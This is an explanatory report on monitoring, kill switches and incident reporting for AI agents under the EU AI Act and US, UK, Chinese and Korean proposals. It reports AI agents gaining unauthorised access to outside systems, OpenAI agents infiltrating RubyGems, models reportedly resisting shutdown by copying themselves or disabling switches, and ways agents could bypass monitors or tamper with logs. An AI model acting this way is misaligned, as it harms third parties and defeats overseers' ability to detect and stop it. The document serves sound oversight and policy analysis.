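Kaptein and colleagues also want every policy to be deterministic, so that the same inputs always give the same score and an auditor can reproduce each decision. This requirement is hard to meet when the monitor is itself an AI model. They suggest treating the model's assessment as another step in the agent's path and then applying a fixed rule to it. An auditor could then check how the rule was applied, but might not be able to reproduce the assessment itself.

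Monitoring is expected to add only modest computing compared with running the agent's language model, although this has not been measured. The monitor can keep a short summary of the agent's path instead of rereading all of it before each action. The summary could include the most sensitive data so far, the number of steps and whether anyone has given approval.

A monitor can check only the actions that pass through it. An agent that can run code might bypass it by contacting a mail system directly, or put a hundred operations into a script that the monitor treats as a single step. Nannini and colleagues consider the provider's basic compliance task to be a full inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. This inventory would also show which channels the monitor has to cover.

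### The arithmetic of alerts

In a hypothetical example, a company's agents take 50,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. Its monitor catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

The monitor raises 9 correct alerts and about 500 false ones. At two minutes each, people need 17 hours to review the alerts, compared with about 1,667 hours to check all 50,000 actions. If an employee can review carefully for six hours a day, the monitor reduces the number of reviewers needed from about 280 to three.

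Reviewers make mistakes too. If they recognise 80% of the real alerts, they stop 7.2 of the 10 harmful actions. The monitor misses one, and the reviewers let 1.8 through. If they also mistake 5% of the false alerts for real ones, they block 25 harmless actions a day, more than three times the number of harmful ones they stop.

| Monitor catches | Monitor wrongly flags | Reviewers recognise | Alerts a day | Review hours | Harmful actions stopped |
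|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 80% | 509 | 17 | 7.2 |
| 99% | 1% | 80% | 510 | 17 | 7.9 |
| 90% | 0.1% | 80% | 59 | 2 | 7.2 |
| 90% | 5% | 80% | 2,509 | 84 | 7.2 |
| 99% | 5% | 50% | 2,509 | 84 | 5.0 |

The false-alarm rate determines nearly all of the workload, because almost every action is harmless. The last row describes a company that makes its monitor more sensitive without hiring more reviewers. The monitor flags more harmful actions, but the reviewers hurry and recognise only 50% of the real alerts, so more harm gets through. The 50% is an assumption, but reviewers are unlikely to stay as careful with five times as many alerts.

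In the first row, only one alert in 57 is real. Safer agents can make the reviewer's job harder. If the agents took only one harmful action a day, there would still be about 500 alerts, and a reviewer could go a whole day without seeing a real one.

Delays in review also reduce how much harm a monitor prevents. The figure of 7.2 assumes that the monitor holds each flagged action until someone has reviewed it. Suppose instead that it only raises an alarm. Suppose also that, of every ten harmful actions, four do their damage at once, three within a few hours and three after more than a day. Reviewers would then prevent the damage from 4.3 of the 10 if they responded within minutes, but from only 2.2 if they read the alerts the next day.

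Holding actions for review avoids this but delays harmless work. If all 509 alerts arrive during an eight-hour day, a single reviewer who clears 30 an hour still has 269 waiting at the end. The last of these would wait another nine hours, and almost all of them would be harmless.

### Monitoring in practice

The best evidence from 2026 comes from companies that develop advanced models and use agents internally. METR, an independent evaluator, studied monitoring at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Progress Report* (2026) found that the companies' monitoring systems caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but that they varied in quality and could be fooled or disabled.

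METR estimated that OpenAI's system could monitor only about 75% to 94% of the traffic from internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or models at least as strong, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). In the illustrative example, 75% coverage would reduce the number of harmful actions stopped from 7.2 to 5.4 if harmful actions were spread evenly across the traffic. They might not be, since an agent could do more harm where nobody had set up monitoring.

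Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. A search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the incidents. The fourth was in one of the transcripts that the search had left out, some of which also had internet access.

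Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. It first searched for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts, which would have taken a person about 307,000 hours at two minutes each. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

This is some evidence that the method works, though the four known incidents may have been easier to find than an unknown one. The search also came too late to prevent anything. The fourth incident dated from January, and Anthropic discovered it in August.

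Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) treats monitoring after the fact separately from measures that block an action, such as confining an agent to a closed environment. It rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, as low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), thought this rating was probably right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less credit to safeguards such as monitoring.

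The reviewers thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples that the public version of the report left out. They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They described their review as relatively lightweight, worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and did not test the monitors. Anthropic had the right to redact or veto the review but made no redactions.

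A monitor can also stop working without anyone noticing. A commentary on the same report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), points out that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, software that sorts content into categories such as harmful and harmless. Monitors need testing, as human reviewers do. A company could send a monitor a few known harmful examples every day and investigate whenever it missed one.

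People can be slow to stop an AI system even after a monitor quickly flags a problem. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) links to a case in which an OpenAI agent found an unapproved way to reach an outside chatbot. The monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours before it was stopped. An agent that acts every ten seconds could take 900 actions in that time. A company that measured only how quickly its monitor raised alerts would miss most of the delay.

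Rein adds that logs have made recent misbehaviour much easier to notice, but they help only if the agent cannot alter them. He recommends treating whatever an agent writes about its own work as untrusted, and treating the systems that record and display it as security-critical and protecting them accordingly. At a minimum, a company could store the log where the agent has no permission to write.

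Kaptein and colleagues assume that agents do not plan their actions around the monitor, but admit that this assumption is fragile. An agent that remembered its past scores could learn to keep every step's score below the threshold while still reaching a forbidden result. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to finish them or to appear to have finished them. A company would be unwise to rely on the assumption for long, although METR's finding does not show that agents plan around monitors.

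A retailer would probably buy its monitor and have fewer people to read the alerts. It would also have much less traffic to watch, and its agent would have fewer ways to cause harm than an agent working inside an AI company's own systems.

### Proposals for mandatory monitoring

The logging and monitoring duties apply only to high-risk systems, so they usually don't cover coding agents. In November 2026, two groups that advise the European Commission, the Group of Chief Scientific Advisors and the European Group on Ethics, called for continuous monitoring as part of a stronger AI safety system. Their joint statement, *The next phase of artificial intelligence* (Ethics Advice Mechanism), also recommends stronger testing, human oversight and safeguards for uses that are high-risk, highly autonomous or hard to reverse.

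The statement's criteria would cover agents that the Act's list of purposes leaves out. But the statement is advice, not a draft law, and lawmakers would have to define the criteria more precisely. For example, how hard it is to reverse the deletion of a database depends on whether there is a backup.

*Article 14 at runtime* (2026), a discussion thread on a website that the Commission hosts, contains a more detailed proposal. The opening post interprets the existing Act as already requiring oversight of each consequential action a high-risk agent takes. The monitor would allow each action, refuse it or send it to a person, and record the reason in a log that reveals tampering. It would also report how uncertain its risk score is. With a score of 0.4, the company should be quicker to involve a person if the true value could be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.85 than if it probably lies between 0.35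 and 0.45.

Article 14 does not mention decisions about individual actions, so this is better understood as a proposal for how to comply than as a description of the law. The post also promotes Vaara, an open-source tool that does much of what the post recommends.

Remy Wehrung objects in the thread that nobody regulates banks by checking every keystroke of every employee, and that checking every action of an agent could make it too slow to be useful. Henri Sirkkavaara, who defends the proposal, replies that banks automatically score every card payment or transfer, and that people look at only a small fraction of them. A company can also adjust how many actions its monitor flags.

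This answers most of the objection to universal human review, but it is less convincing about the remaining cost, because a company that flags fewer actions to save money will usually miss more harmful ones. A small firm might not be able to spare even one full-time reviewer. Lawmakers could limit the duty to actions that are hard to undo, which would leave such a firm with far fewer alerts.

Wehrung also asks why anyone would give an agent permission to read, export and delete data. Sirkkavaara answers that without a record of what the agent did, outsiders have only the company's word that the permissions were justified. Both are right, but limiting permissions should usually come first because it takes fewer resources. For example, a company does not need to monitor an agent's rejections if the agent cannot send them.

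Privacy is a harder problem because the monitor has to process the applicants' data to check the retailer's agent, and may store much of it. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that the log contains the information it is supposed to protect. They suggest keeping two sets of records. Auditors could routinely see the type of action the agent took and the monitor's decision, but only people investigating an incident could open the content.

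Janssen's labels would fit this arrangement, since a log can record that an email contained health data without storing the data itself. But if the software applied the wrong label, an auditor would have to open the email to discover the mistake. The retailer would have to let someone check a sample of the emails, so one more person would read a few applicants' details.

Wehrung is also concerned that a monitor nobody can inspect only moves the opacity from the agent to its overseer. Sirkkavaara proposes publishing the monitor's code, which would let customers and authorities examine it but could also help an attacker find out what it misses. A company could publish the code and keep the monitor's thresholds and test cases confidential, as long as the authority could see them.

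## Stop functions and kill-switch proposals

An AI system can keep running after someone notices a problem, as the agent in the OpenAI case did for hours after a person began reviewing the alert. Article 14(4)(e) of the AI Act covers stopping a high-risk system and requires that the stop leave it in a safe state.

### What a stop control has to do

The provider must enable the people assigned to oversight to trigger the halt. The provision does not prevent others from triggering it too, so a deployer could give a stop button to a night guard or let an automated monitor halt the system. A company might let any employee pause an agent but only a manager restart it, because an unnecessary pause usually does less harm than failing to pause when needed.

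A stop function has to halt the system, so a button that closes the chat window while the agent keeps working in the background would not be enough. With an agent, the system may include sub-agents, which it starts to handle parts of a task, and any actions it has scheduled for later. The system need not include the underlying model, which may be serving thousands of other customers. The overseer can also intervene without halting everything, for example by removing the agent's access to email.

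The Act does not define a safe state. The term generally means a condition in which the halted system causes no further harm, and cutting the power does not always achieve this. Cutting the power is right for a saw that has caught someone's sleeve, but it could make a robot arm drop the sheet of glass it is carrying. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three kinds of stop. A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately, a category 1 stop cuts it once the machine has come to rest, and a category 2 stop leaves it on after the machine has stopped.

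With software, an operator can similarly end the program immediately, let it finish its current step, or freeze it with its memory intact so that people can see what it was doing. The right choice depends on the task, so the provider has to work out which state is safe for each intended use.

### Stopping an agent during a payment run

Suppose a manufacturer's agent is paying 200 supplier invoices, averaging €5,000 each, at one every three seconds. One of its sub-agents compares invoices with delivery notes, and another updates suppliers' bank details. Just over six minutes into the run, an accountant notices that several account numbers changed overnight, suspects fraud and presses stop. The bank has accepted 120 payments, worth about €600,000. Another five have been sent to the bank but not confirmed, and 75 have not been sent. Paying invoices is not a high-risk use, so Article 14 would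 not require this stop control, but a high-risk agent that handled money would need much the same steps.

A stop control for an agent that makes payments first has to block new ones. It should do this at the connection to the bank, because telling the agent to stop works only if the agent reads the message and follows it. Payments the agent has already scheduled with the bank need to be cancelled separately, because the bank will send them whether or not the agent is running.

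The company then revokes the agent's credentials, the digital keys it uses to log in to the bank and the supplier database, in case some part of the agent is still active. Some keys keep working until they expire, perhaps an hour later, unless the bank also rejects keys it has already issued. The company can also revoke credentials too early. If only the agent's key can cancel scheduled payments, revoking it leaves the accountant unable to cancel them. If the payroll software shares that key, revoking it also stops salary payments.

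Sub-agents may keep running after the main agent is paused. Each can be a separate program with its own credentials, so one that updates bank details could go on entering false account numbers. A company therefore needs a list of everything its agent has started. It must also switch off any software that automatically restarts programs after a crash, or the agent may be running again within a minute.

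Stopping the agent does not cancel the 120 payments that the bank has already accepted. Under EU payment law, a customer can generally revoke a payment scheduled for a later day until the end of the business day before. An instant transfer in euros arrives within ten seconds, and after that the company can only ask for its money back. Resending the five unconfirmed payments could pay a supplier twice, but not resending them could leave a supplier unpaid, so someone has to ask the bank about each one. If the agent gave every payment a unique reference, the bank's system may be able to recognise and reject a duplicate.

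People then have to take over. They need their own access to the bank, the reason for the stop, and a list of which payments succeeded, failed or are uncertain. Someone also needs the authority to pay the remaining 75 invoices by hand, because the honest suppliers are still owed.

The system is in a safe state once no part of it can start a payment or change an account number, and people know the status of all 200 payments and are dealing with whatever remains. Reaching that state could take days after someone presses the button.

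### Why a stop can fail

Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that kill switches and rollbacks will work well for agents. A kill switch shuts a system down when certain events occur, so someone has to anticipate and specify those events, which is often impossible when an agent works on its own in unfamiliar situations. Their objection is strongest for automatic triggers, because a person can react to something nobody specified. The accountant could do so, but only because she happened to look at the account numbers.

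A rollback returns a system to an earlier condition, and Gardhouse and colleagues point out that this requires a clearly defined safe state. There may be no such state after consequential and irreversible actions. The manufacturer can restore yesterday's supplier database, with the correct account numbers, but this does not recover money that a fraudster has already withdrawn.

A stop also works only on copies of a system that someone controls, and anyone who has downloaded a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) can run it on their own computers. A model may also resist being stopped. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* reports that models have already tried to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable the switch.

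Stopping an AI system can itself cause harm. A hospital that switches off a dosing system at night, for example, needs enough nurses on duty to calculate doses by hand. The risk of such harm can also delay the decision to stop, because an operator who expects blame for an outage has a reason to wait for more evidence while the system keeps running.

Companies can reduce most of these problems by limiting what an agent can do before anyone needs to stop it. If the manufacturer had made its agent wait for a check after every 20 payments, no more than about €100,000 would have been at risk at a time, however late the accountant noticed the fraud. If it had held each payment for an hour before sending it to the bank, the accountant could have cancelled all 120. The manufacturer could have adopted either measure without foreseeing this fraud.

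An hour's delay does little harm when an agent is paying invoices, but it would make an agent that directs ambulances useless. Gardhouse and colleagues note more generally that oversight can undermine the main attraction of agents, their ability to work by themselves. Staged limits also don't help if a single action can be disastrous, or if the copy causing trouble belongs to someone else.

### A control, a duty and an order

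Article 14 of the AI Act requires the provider to supply a stop button but does not specify when anyone must use it.

A deployer can meet its Article 26 duty to suspend use of a risky system without a stop button, by giving the system no more work. Under Article 20, providers must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall their high-risk system if they have reason to think that it breaches the Act.

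Under Article 79 of the EU AI Act, a national market surveillance authority that finds a dangerous system in breach of the Act must require the company to correct, withdraw or recall it. The authority sets a deadline of no more than 15 working days. If the company does not act, the authority can restrict or prohibit the system. This procedure suits a defective product on sale across a country, but it is far too slow for an agent that makes 20 payments a minute. An accountant overseeing that agent would still need a stop button, even with a very active regulator.

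### The AI Office's powers over models

The AI Office gained a power of this kind over general-purpose models in August 2026. As Soares reports, the Office can ask a provider to restrict a model's availability on the EU market, withdraw the model or recall it. For AI systems, the Act defines withdrawal as preventing further supply, and recall as getting a system back from deployers, taking it out of service or disabling its use. The Act has no separate definitions for models. For a model that customers use over the internet, a recall would presumably mean cutting off their access in the EU.

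Under Article 93, the Office can first hold a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers commitments that deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. The Act describes the measures as requests, but a provider that ignores one risks a fine. The power is therefore better suited to a persistent danger than an emergency lasting a few hours. By September the Commission had sent its first formal requests for information, on subjects such as security and outside testing.

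The dispute over models still in testing arises because the AI Act is built around concepts such as placing on the market, as the legal researcher Gianmarco Gori explained to Soares. Article 2 also excludes research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. It is hard to see how the Office could recall a model that has not been supplied to any customer.

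The Commission answered that providers' duties begin with a model's main training run. Even if that is correct, it does not settle the dispute, because a duty to manage risks during training does not imply a power to withdraw the model from a market it has never entered. Even Brando Benifei, who thinks the Office's powers are sufficient, spoke of restricting or recalling dangerous models "placed on the EU market".

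The Office would probably have a stronger legal case for requesting safety measures, which Article 93 also allows. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that regulators clarify which measures they could require, such as restricting a model's internet access until its provider has fixed the problem. Pandit considers market restriction one of the Act's strongest tools, but he warns that a provider can respond by announcing that it has shut the model down and switched to another, which may have the same fault.

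### Laws and bills on shutdown

Lawmakers elsewhere have considered directly requiring a shutdown capability or giving the state the power to use one. The table also includes weaker measures that people sometimes call kill switches.

| Measure | Trigger | Who must comply | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 | Conditions in the developer's own safety plan | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million; operators of large computing clusters | Vetoed in September 2024 |
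| Seoul commitments | Risks above thresholds that each company sets | 16 companies at first | Voluntary since May 2024 |
| US AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | A "covered incident", such as loss of control | Large commercial providers of models that cost over $100 million in computing | In a House committee |
| UK amendment NC12 | An "AI security or operational emergency" | Data centres and the AI systems in them | Rejected by the government in September 2026 |
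| China's generative AI measures | Illegal content or serious violations | Generative AI services open to the public | In force since August 2023 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Violations of the Act | AI businesses | In force since January 2026 |

California's SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" before they began training a large model. The shutdown would have covered the training, the model and any modified versions under the developer's control. Developers would also have had to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill because it singled out models by size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings, which he thought could give the public a false sense of security. SB 53, which he signed a year later, relies on transparency and incident reporting and has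 no shutdown requirement.

In the Seoul commitments, companies promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they set themselves. Some newspapers called this a kill switch, but it does not commit the companies to being able to stop a model that is already running. There is no penalty for breaking the promise.

Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the U.S. House in July 2026. The bill goes further than SB 1047 because it would let the government order a shutdown. It would cover companies that offer such a model to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it. These companies would have to be able to stop the model from producing output, cut off particular users and shut the model down completely.

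When writing the detailed rules, the Department of Homeland Security would have to consider a graduated approach when there is a credible risk of an incident. A company might slow the model, disable one of its capabilities, or move a dependent service to a backup or an earlier version. The department would also have to consider whether such measures could disrupt critical infrastructure. These provisions partly address the objection that stopping a system can itself cause harm.

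Once the department determined that a covered incident had occurred, it could order proportionate action after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider but would have to obey in the meantime. If the department did not reply within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Defying an emergency order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

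The bill defines a covered incident broadly. The definition includes unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of damage, but also a "loss-of-control scenario", which requires no minimum harm. An agent that changed its own safety restrictions without permission could qualify even if nothing else happened. This lets the department act before anyone is hurt, but it also gives officials considerable discretion. Only the proportionality requirement would keep them from ordering a shutdown over something minor.

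The definition excludes whatever happens during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the OpenAI breach behind the bill began in a test of an unreleased model. The bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, so Lieu could answer that the test was over once the model reached another company's systems. But the bill applies to technology that a company offers to others, and OpenAI was not yet offering this model to anyone. Congress may therefore leave the same gap as the EU.

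Lieu wants the House to pass the bill before the current Congress ends in early January. Otherwise someone will have to reintroduce it, although by then Lieu will be in the leadership of a Democratic House. In the Senate, John Kennedy planned to introduce his own kill-switch bill in mid-September (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*), but senators did not expect any of the AI bills before them to advance.

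The Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed adding a clause to the UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Under the clause, regulations could have allowed a minister to order the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems in them. The text appears in *Alex Sobel's amendment* by ControlAI, a campaign group that worked with Sobel on the proposal. ControlAI says more than ten MPs from several parties support the proposal. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reports that the Liberal Democrat Tim Clement-Jones proposed similar powers in the House of Lords as a "vital safety net".

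The government replied that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack*). It argued that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if the model remained available elsewhere, according to a BBC report reposted by Slashdot (2026, *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*).

A month later the government announced its own measures. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, the AI minister Kanishka Narayan (2026) told Parliament that officials were planning how to respond when agents cause serious harm and considering how the bill could protect essential services against loss of control. The government then tabled a new clause. Smith (2026) argues in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the clause would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere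 in the world and make them test their models. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes what appears to be the same clause more modestly, as a way to learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring.

China's measures deal mainly with content. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, correct the model and report to the authorities. The authorities can order a service to suspend operations after serious violations, and they can have foreign services blocked. China's non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, from September 2025, adds preventing loss of control as a principle.

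South Korea's act requires human supervision of high-impact AI and requires developers of the largest models to set up systems for responding to safety incidents. It does not explicitly require a kill switch. The science minister can order a company to stop violating the act, but the maximum fine for disobeying is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), about a thousandth of the American bill's maximum for a single day.

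### Whether to mandate a kill switch

One argument for a legal duty is that safety planning cannot depend on voluntary promises alone. Lawmakers cite OpenAI's breach as evidence of this, according to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*. A company may also wait too long to stop its own model because it loses money while the model is down. A shutdown order may be impossible to carry out quickly unless someone has already listed the model's copies, credentials and dependent services.

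The British government's objection is a good argument against a power to block access, because an agent running in another country could attack British hospitals even if nobody in Britain could use it. The objection is weaker against a power over data centres in Britain, because shutting one down would stop whatever was running there. But a data centre may also host hospital records and payment systems, so ministers would rarely want to shut down a whole building, which makes the part of Sobel's clause that covers individual AI systems more useful.

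In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026), Kevin Frazier and Lisa Klaassen raise the concern that it is unclear who would trigger a kill switch, what it would shut off and when using it would be justified. The American bill names an official and lists possible measures, so its main weakness is that it leaves unclear when using them would be justified. A government could also abuse the power by using it against a company it disliked, and hackers who gained control of a shutdown mechanism could disable every service that relied on the model.

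Stop requirements are hardest to apply to models with openly available weights. Once a developer has published the weights, it cannot stop the copies others have downloaded, and neither the AI Office nor an American official could make it do so. A law requiring developers to be able to stop every copy would in effect ban them from publishing weights. Such a ban would remove a danger, but it would also prevent researchers from examining the models closely and small firms from running them without depending on a supplier.

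SB 1047 avoided this problem by limiting the shutdown to copies under the developer's control. The American bill covers technology offered through "a programmatic interface, hosted service, or other similar mechanism", and it is unclear whether a download counts. The department would have to consider how companies release weights when it updates the definitions. If downloads do not count, the bill will leave out the models that are hardest to stop. If they do, a developer could have a duty it cannot fulfil. Smith sees a related problem in the British clause, under which the developer of an open-weight model could become a regulated "critical supplier" because an energy company uses the model.

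Lawmakers could instead place the duty on whoever operates the computers that run the model. SB 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down the computing power that certain customers used, which they could have done without controlling the model's weights. This approach would work best for models too large to run anywhere else. The operator would still have to find out which customer was running the dangerous copy, and customers may not want their cloud company to monitor them that closely.

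## Reporting and escalating incidents

When a company stops a faulty AI system, other companies may still be running the same software. The AI Act therefore requires companies to report serious incidents, under Article 73 for high-risk systems and Article 55 for general-purpose models with systemic risk. The deployer of a high-risk system is often the first to notice an incident.

### What the deployer must do

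Suppose a recruiter at the retailer notices that the office agent has ranked nearly every applicant with a career gap at the bottom, and that most of these applicants are women. If the retailer has reason to think that using the agent as instructed presents a risk, Article 26(5) requires it to suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay.

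If the retailer identifies a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. This second duty doesn't include suspending the system, but a serious incident will usually also give the retailer reason to think that the system presents a risk.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the provider does not answer within 24 hours, the retailer must take over the provider's reporting duties. The retailer could probably fill in a form but would struggle to investigate software whose inner workings it cannot see.

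The Act required the Commission to issue this guidance by 2 August 2025, and the draft came out that September. The law firm Latham & Watkins (2025) expected the final version to apply from August 2026. The Commission does not appear to have adopted it by early December, although the postponement of the high-risk duties to December 2027 has given it more time.

### What counts as a serious incident

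Under Article 3(49), an incident is serious if an AI system's malfunction, or another incident involving the system, directly or indirectly causes any of these harms:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of obligations under EU law intended to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

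The 2026 amendments did not change this definition or Article 26, according to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the text. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports that industry has criticised many of the terms as vague.

Under the draft guidance, harm is indirect if, for example, software misreads a scan and a doctor then chooses the wrong treatment. The guidance treats a disruption as irreversible if it destroys equipment that has no readily available replacement, or records that nobody can reliably restore. A software fault that cut off a city's electricity for six hours might therefore not count as an infrastructure incident, but it would still be a serious incident if a patient died because of it.

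The Act does not require an infringement of fundamental rights to be serious for it to be reportable. But the European Commission proposes that companies report only infringements that significantly interfere with rights on a large scale, so that authorities don't receive reports that need no action. One of its examples is a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their gender or ethnicity. The retailer's agent may qualify, since penalising career gaps can disadvantage women even if the software does not use gender.

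The draft is less clear about harm to a single person. Its examples of indirect harm include a credit-scoring system that wrongly marks someone as unreliable, leading a lender to refuse them a loan. The definition covers this kind of harm, but one refusal is hardly large-scale. The Commission should say whether the lender's software provider has to report such a case.

### The provider's deadlines

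*Article 73* of the European Union's AI Act requires the provider to report an incident to the market surveillance authority of the member state where it occurred. The provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. If someone has died, the provider must report as soon as it suspects a link, and within 10 days. The limit is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement.

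A widespread infringement harms the collective interests of people in several member states. If the software company had sold the office agent to retailers in France, Spain and Poland, and the agent had disadvantaged women in all three, the company might have two days to report it instead of 15. According to the draft guidance, the infringement must also be a serious incident.

Under the article, the 15 days start when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. The deployer's knowledge probably matters only when the deployer has to report in the provider's place. If so, a retailer that takes a week to tell the software company about an incident delays the start of the software company's 15 days.

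A provider that doesn't yet know what went wrong can send an incomplete report and finish it later. It must then investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must inform the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. For example, the software company may want to correct the agent's ranking on the second day, but the update could overwrite the version that caused the problem. The company doesn't have to wait for permission, so it should be able to fix the agent quickly if it first sends the authorities a short message and saves a copy of that version.

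The authority has seven days from receiving the report to take appropriate measures. It must immediately notify the Commission of any serious incident and, if the incident concerns fundamental rights, inform the bodies that protect those rights.

Providers that already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws need to report only fundamental-rights infringements under Article 73. The same limit applies to AI in medical devices. The European Commission would also apply it to AI that helps run electricity, gas, water and similar services, because the EU's cybersecurity and resilience laws already require incident reports for those services. NIS2, the cybersecurity law, requires an early warning within 24 hours, a notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of the notification.

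The Commission's interpretation of the exemption in Article 73 is doubtful, because the exemption depends on whether the AI provider has an equivalent duty. A firm that sells software to an electricity company may not have one, even though the electricity company does. If the Commission keeps its interpretation, the two-day deadline for infrastructure will rarely apply to the systems for which lawmakers seem to have written it. The authority may then learn about a failure only from the electricity company, which knows less about the software.

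### Incidents involving general-purpose models

Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Providers must report to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities, and must include possible corrective measures. Article 55 sets no deadline in days, but the voluntary code of practice sets deadlines that mostly match those in Article 73.

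| Harm | High-risk systems (Article 73) | General-purpose models (code of practice) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement | 2 days | No separate deadline |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate category | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment; infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | 15 days |

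Under the code, the time limit for the first report starts when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved. The provider then sends an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. A provider that has not signed the code must still report without undue delay, but it has more room to argue about what counts as undue delay.

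Cybersecurity breaches are the incident category that matters most for AI agents that break into other companies' systems, but Article 3(49) does not include them. The European Commission acknowledges in its draft that the article defines serious incidents only for AI systems, not for models. The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models do include cybersecurity breaches, but Fischer and Presta (2026) point out in *AI Goes Off Script* that those guidelines are not binding.

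The Commission has also published a reporting template for these models. According to act legal, the template makes clear that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. This removes one reason not to report, though a company may still worry about its reputation or lawsuits.

### Reporting in California and New York

No US federal law clearly requires companies to report that an AI agent has broken out of a test environment, according to Fischer and Presta. The main rules are state laws for developers of the most advanced models.

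| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for imminent risks, an appropriate authority such as the police | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Essentially the same definition | 72 hours | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |

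Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, with a 72-hour deadline and the same starting date as New York's.

California's definition of an incident is narrow. It covers theft of a model's weights, tampering with them, and loss of control over a model, but only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The last category requires no injury and applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

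Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the definition. New York's shorter deadline will therefore make little difference to incidents like those of 2026, because it applies only to incidents that a company must report.

### RubyGems

In May 2026, OpenAI agents infiltrated RubyGems, an online registry from which programmers download software packages. Ruby Central, which runs the registry, stopped accepting new accounts for four days from 12 May and deleted over 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026). OpenAI said its systems had used the registry only to reach the internet for harmless tasks and to gather public information.

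Independent security researchers made OpenAI's involvement public in September. They alleged that the agents had also tried to exploit a security flaw, but OpenAI said it could not confirm this allegation. A Commission spokesperson then told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident but had received no formal report (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). Both Euractiv and Soares say OpenAI failed to file a report that the AI Act required.

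The relevant duty was in Article 55, which already applied in May, although the AI Office could not yet enforce it. It is less certain whether Article 55 required a report. Nobody was hurt, and a four-day freeze on registrations is reversible. The code's category of cybersecurity breaches is a better fit if the agents attacked the registry, but OpenAI describes much milder conduct. The company that would have to report an incident is also the first to judge how serious it was.

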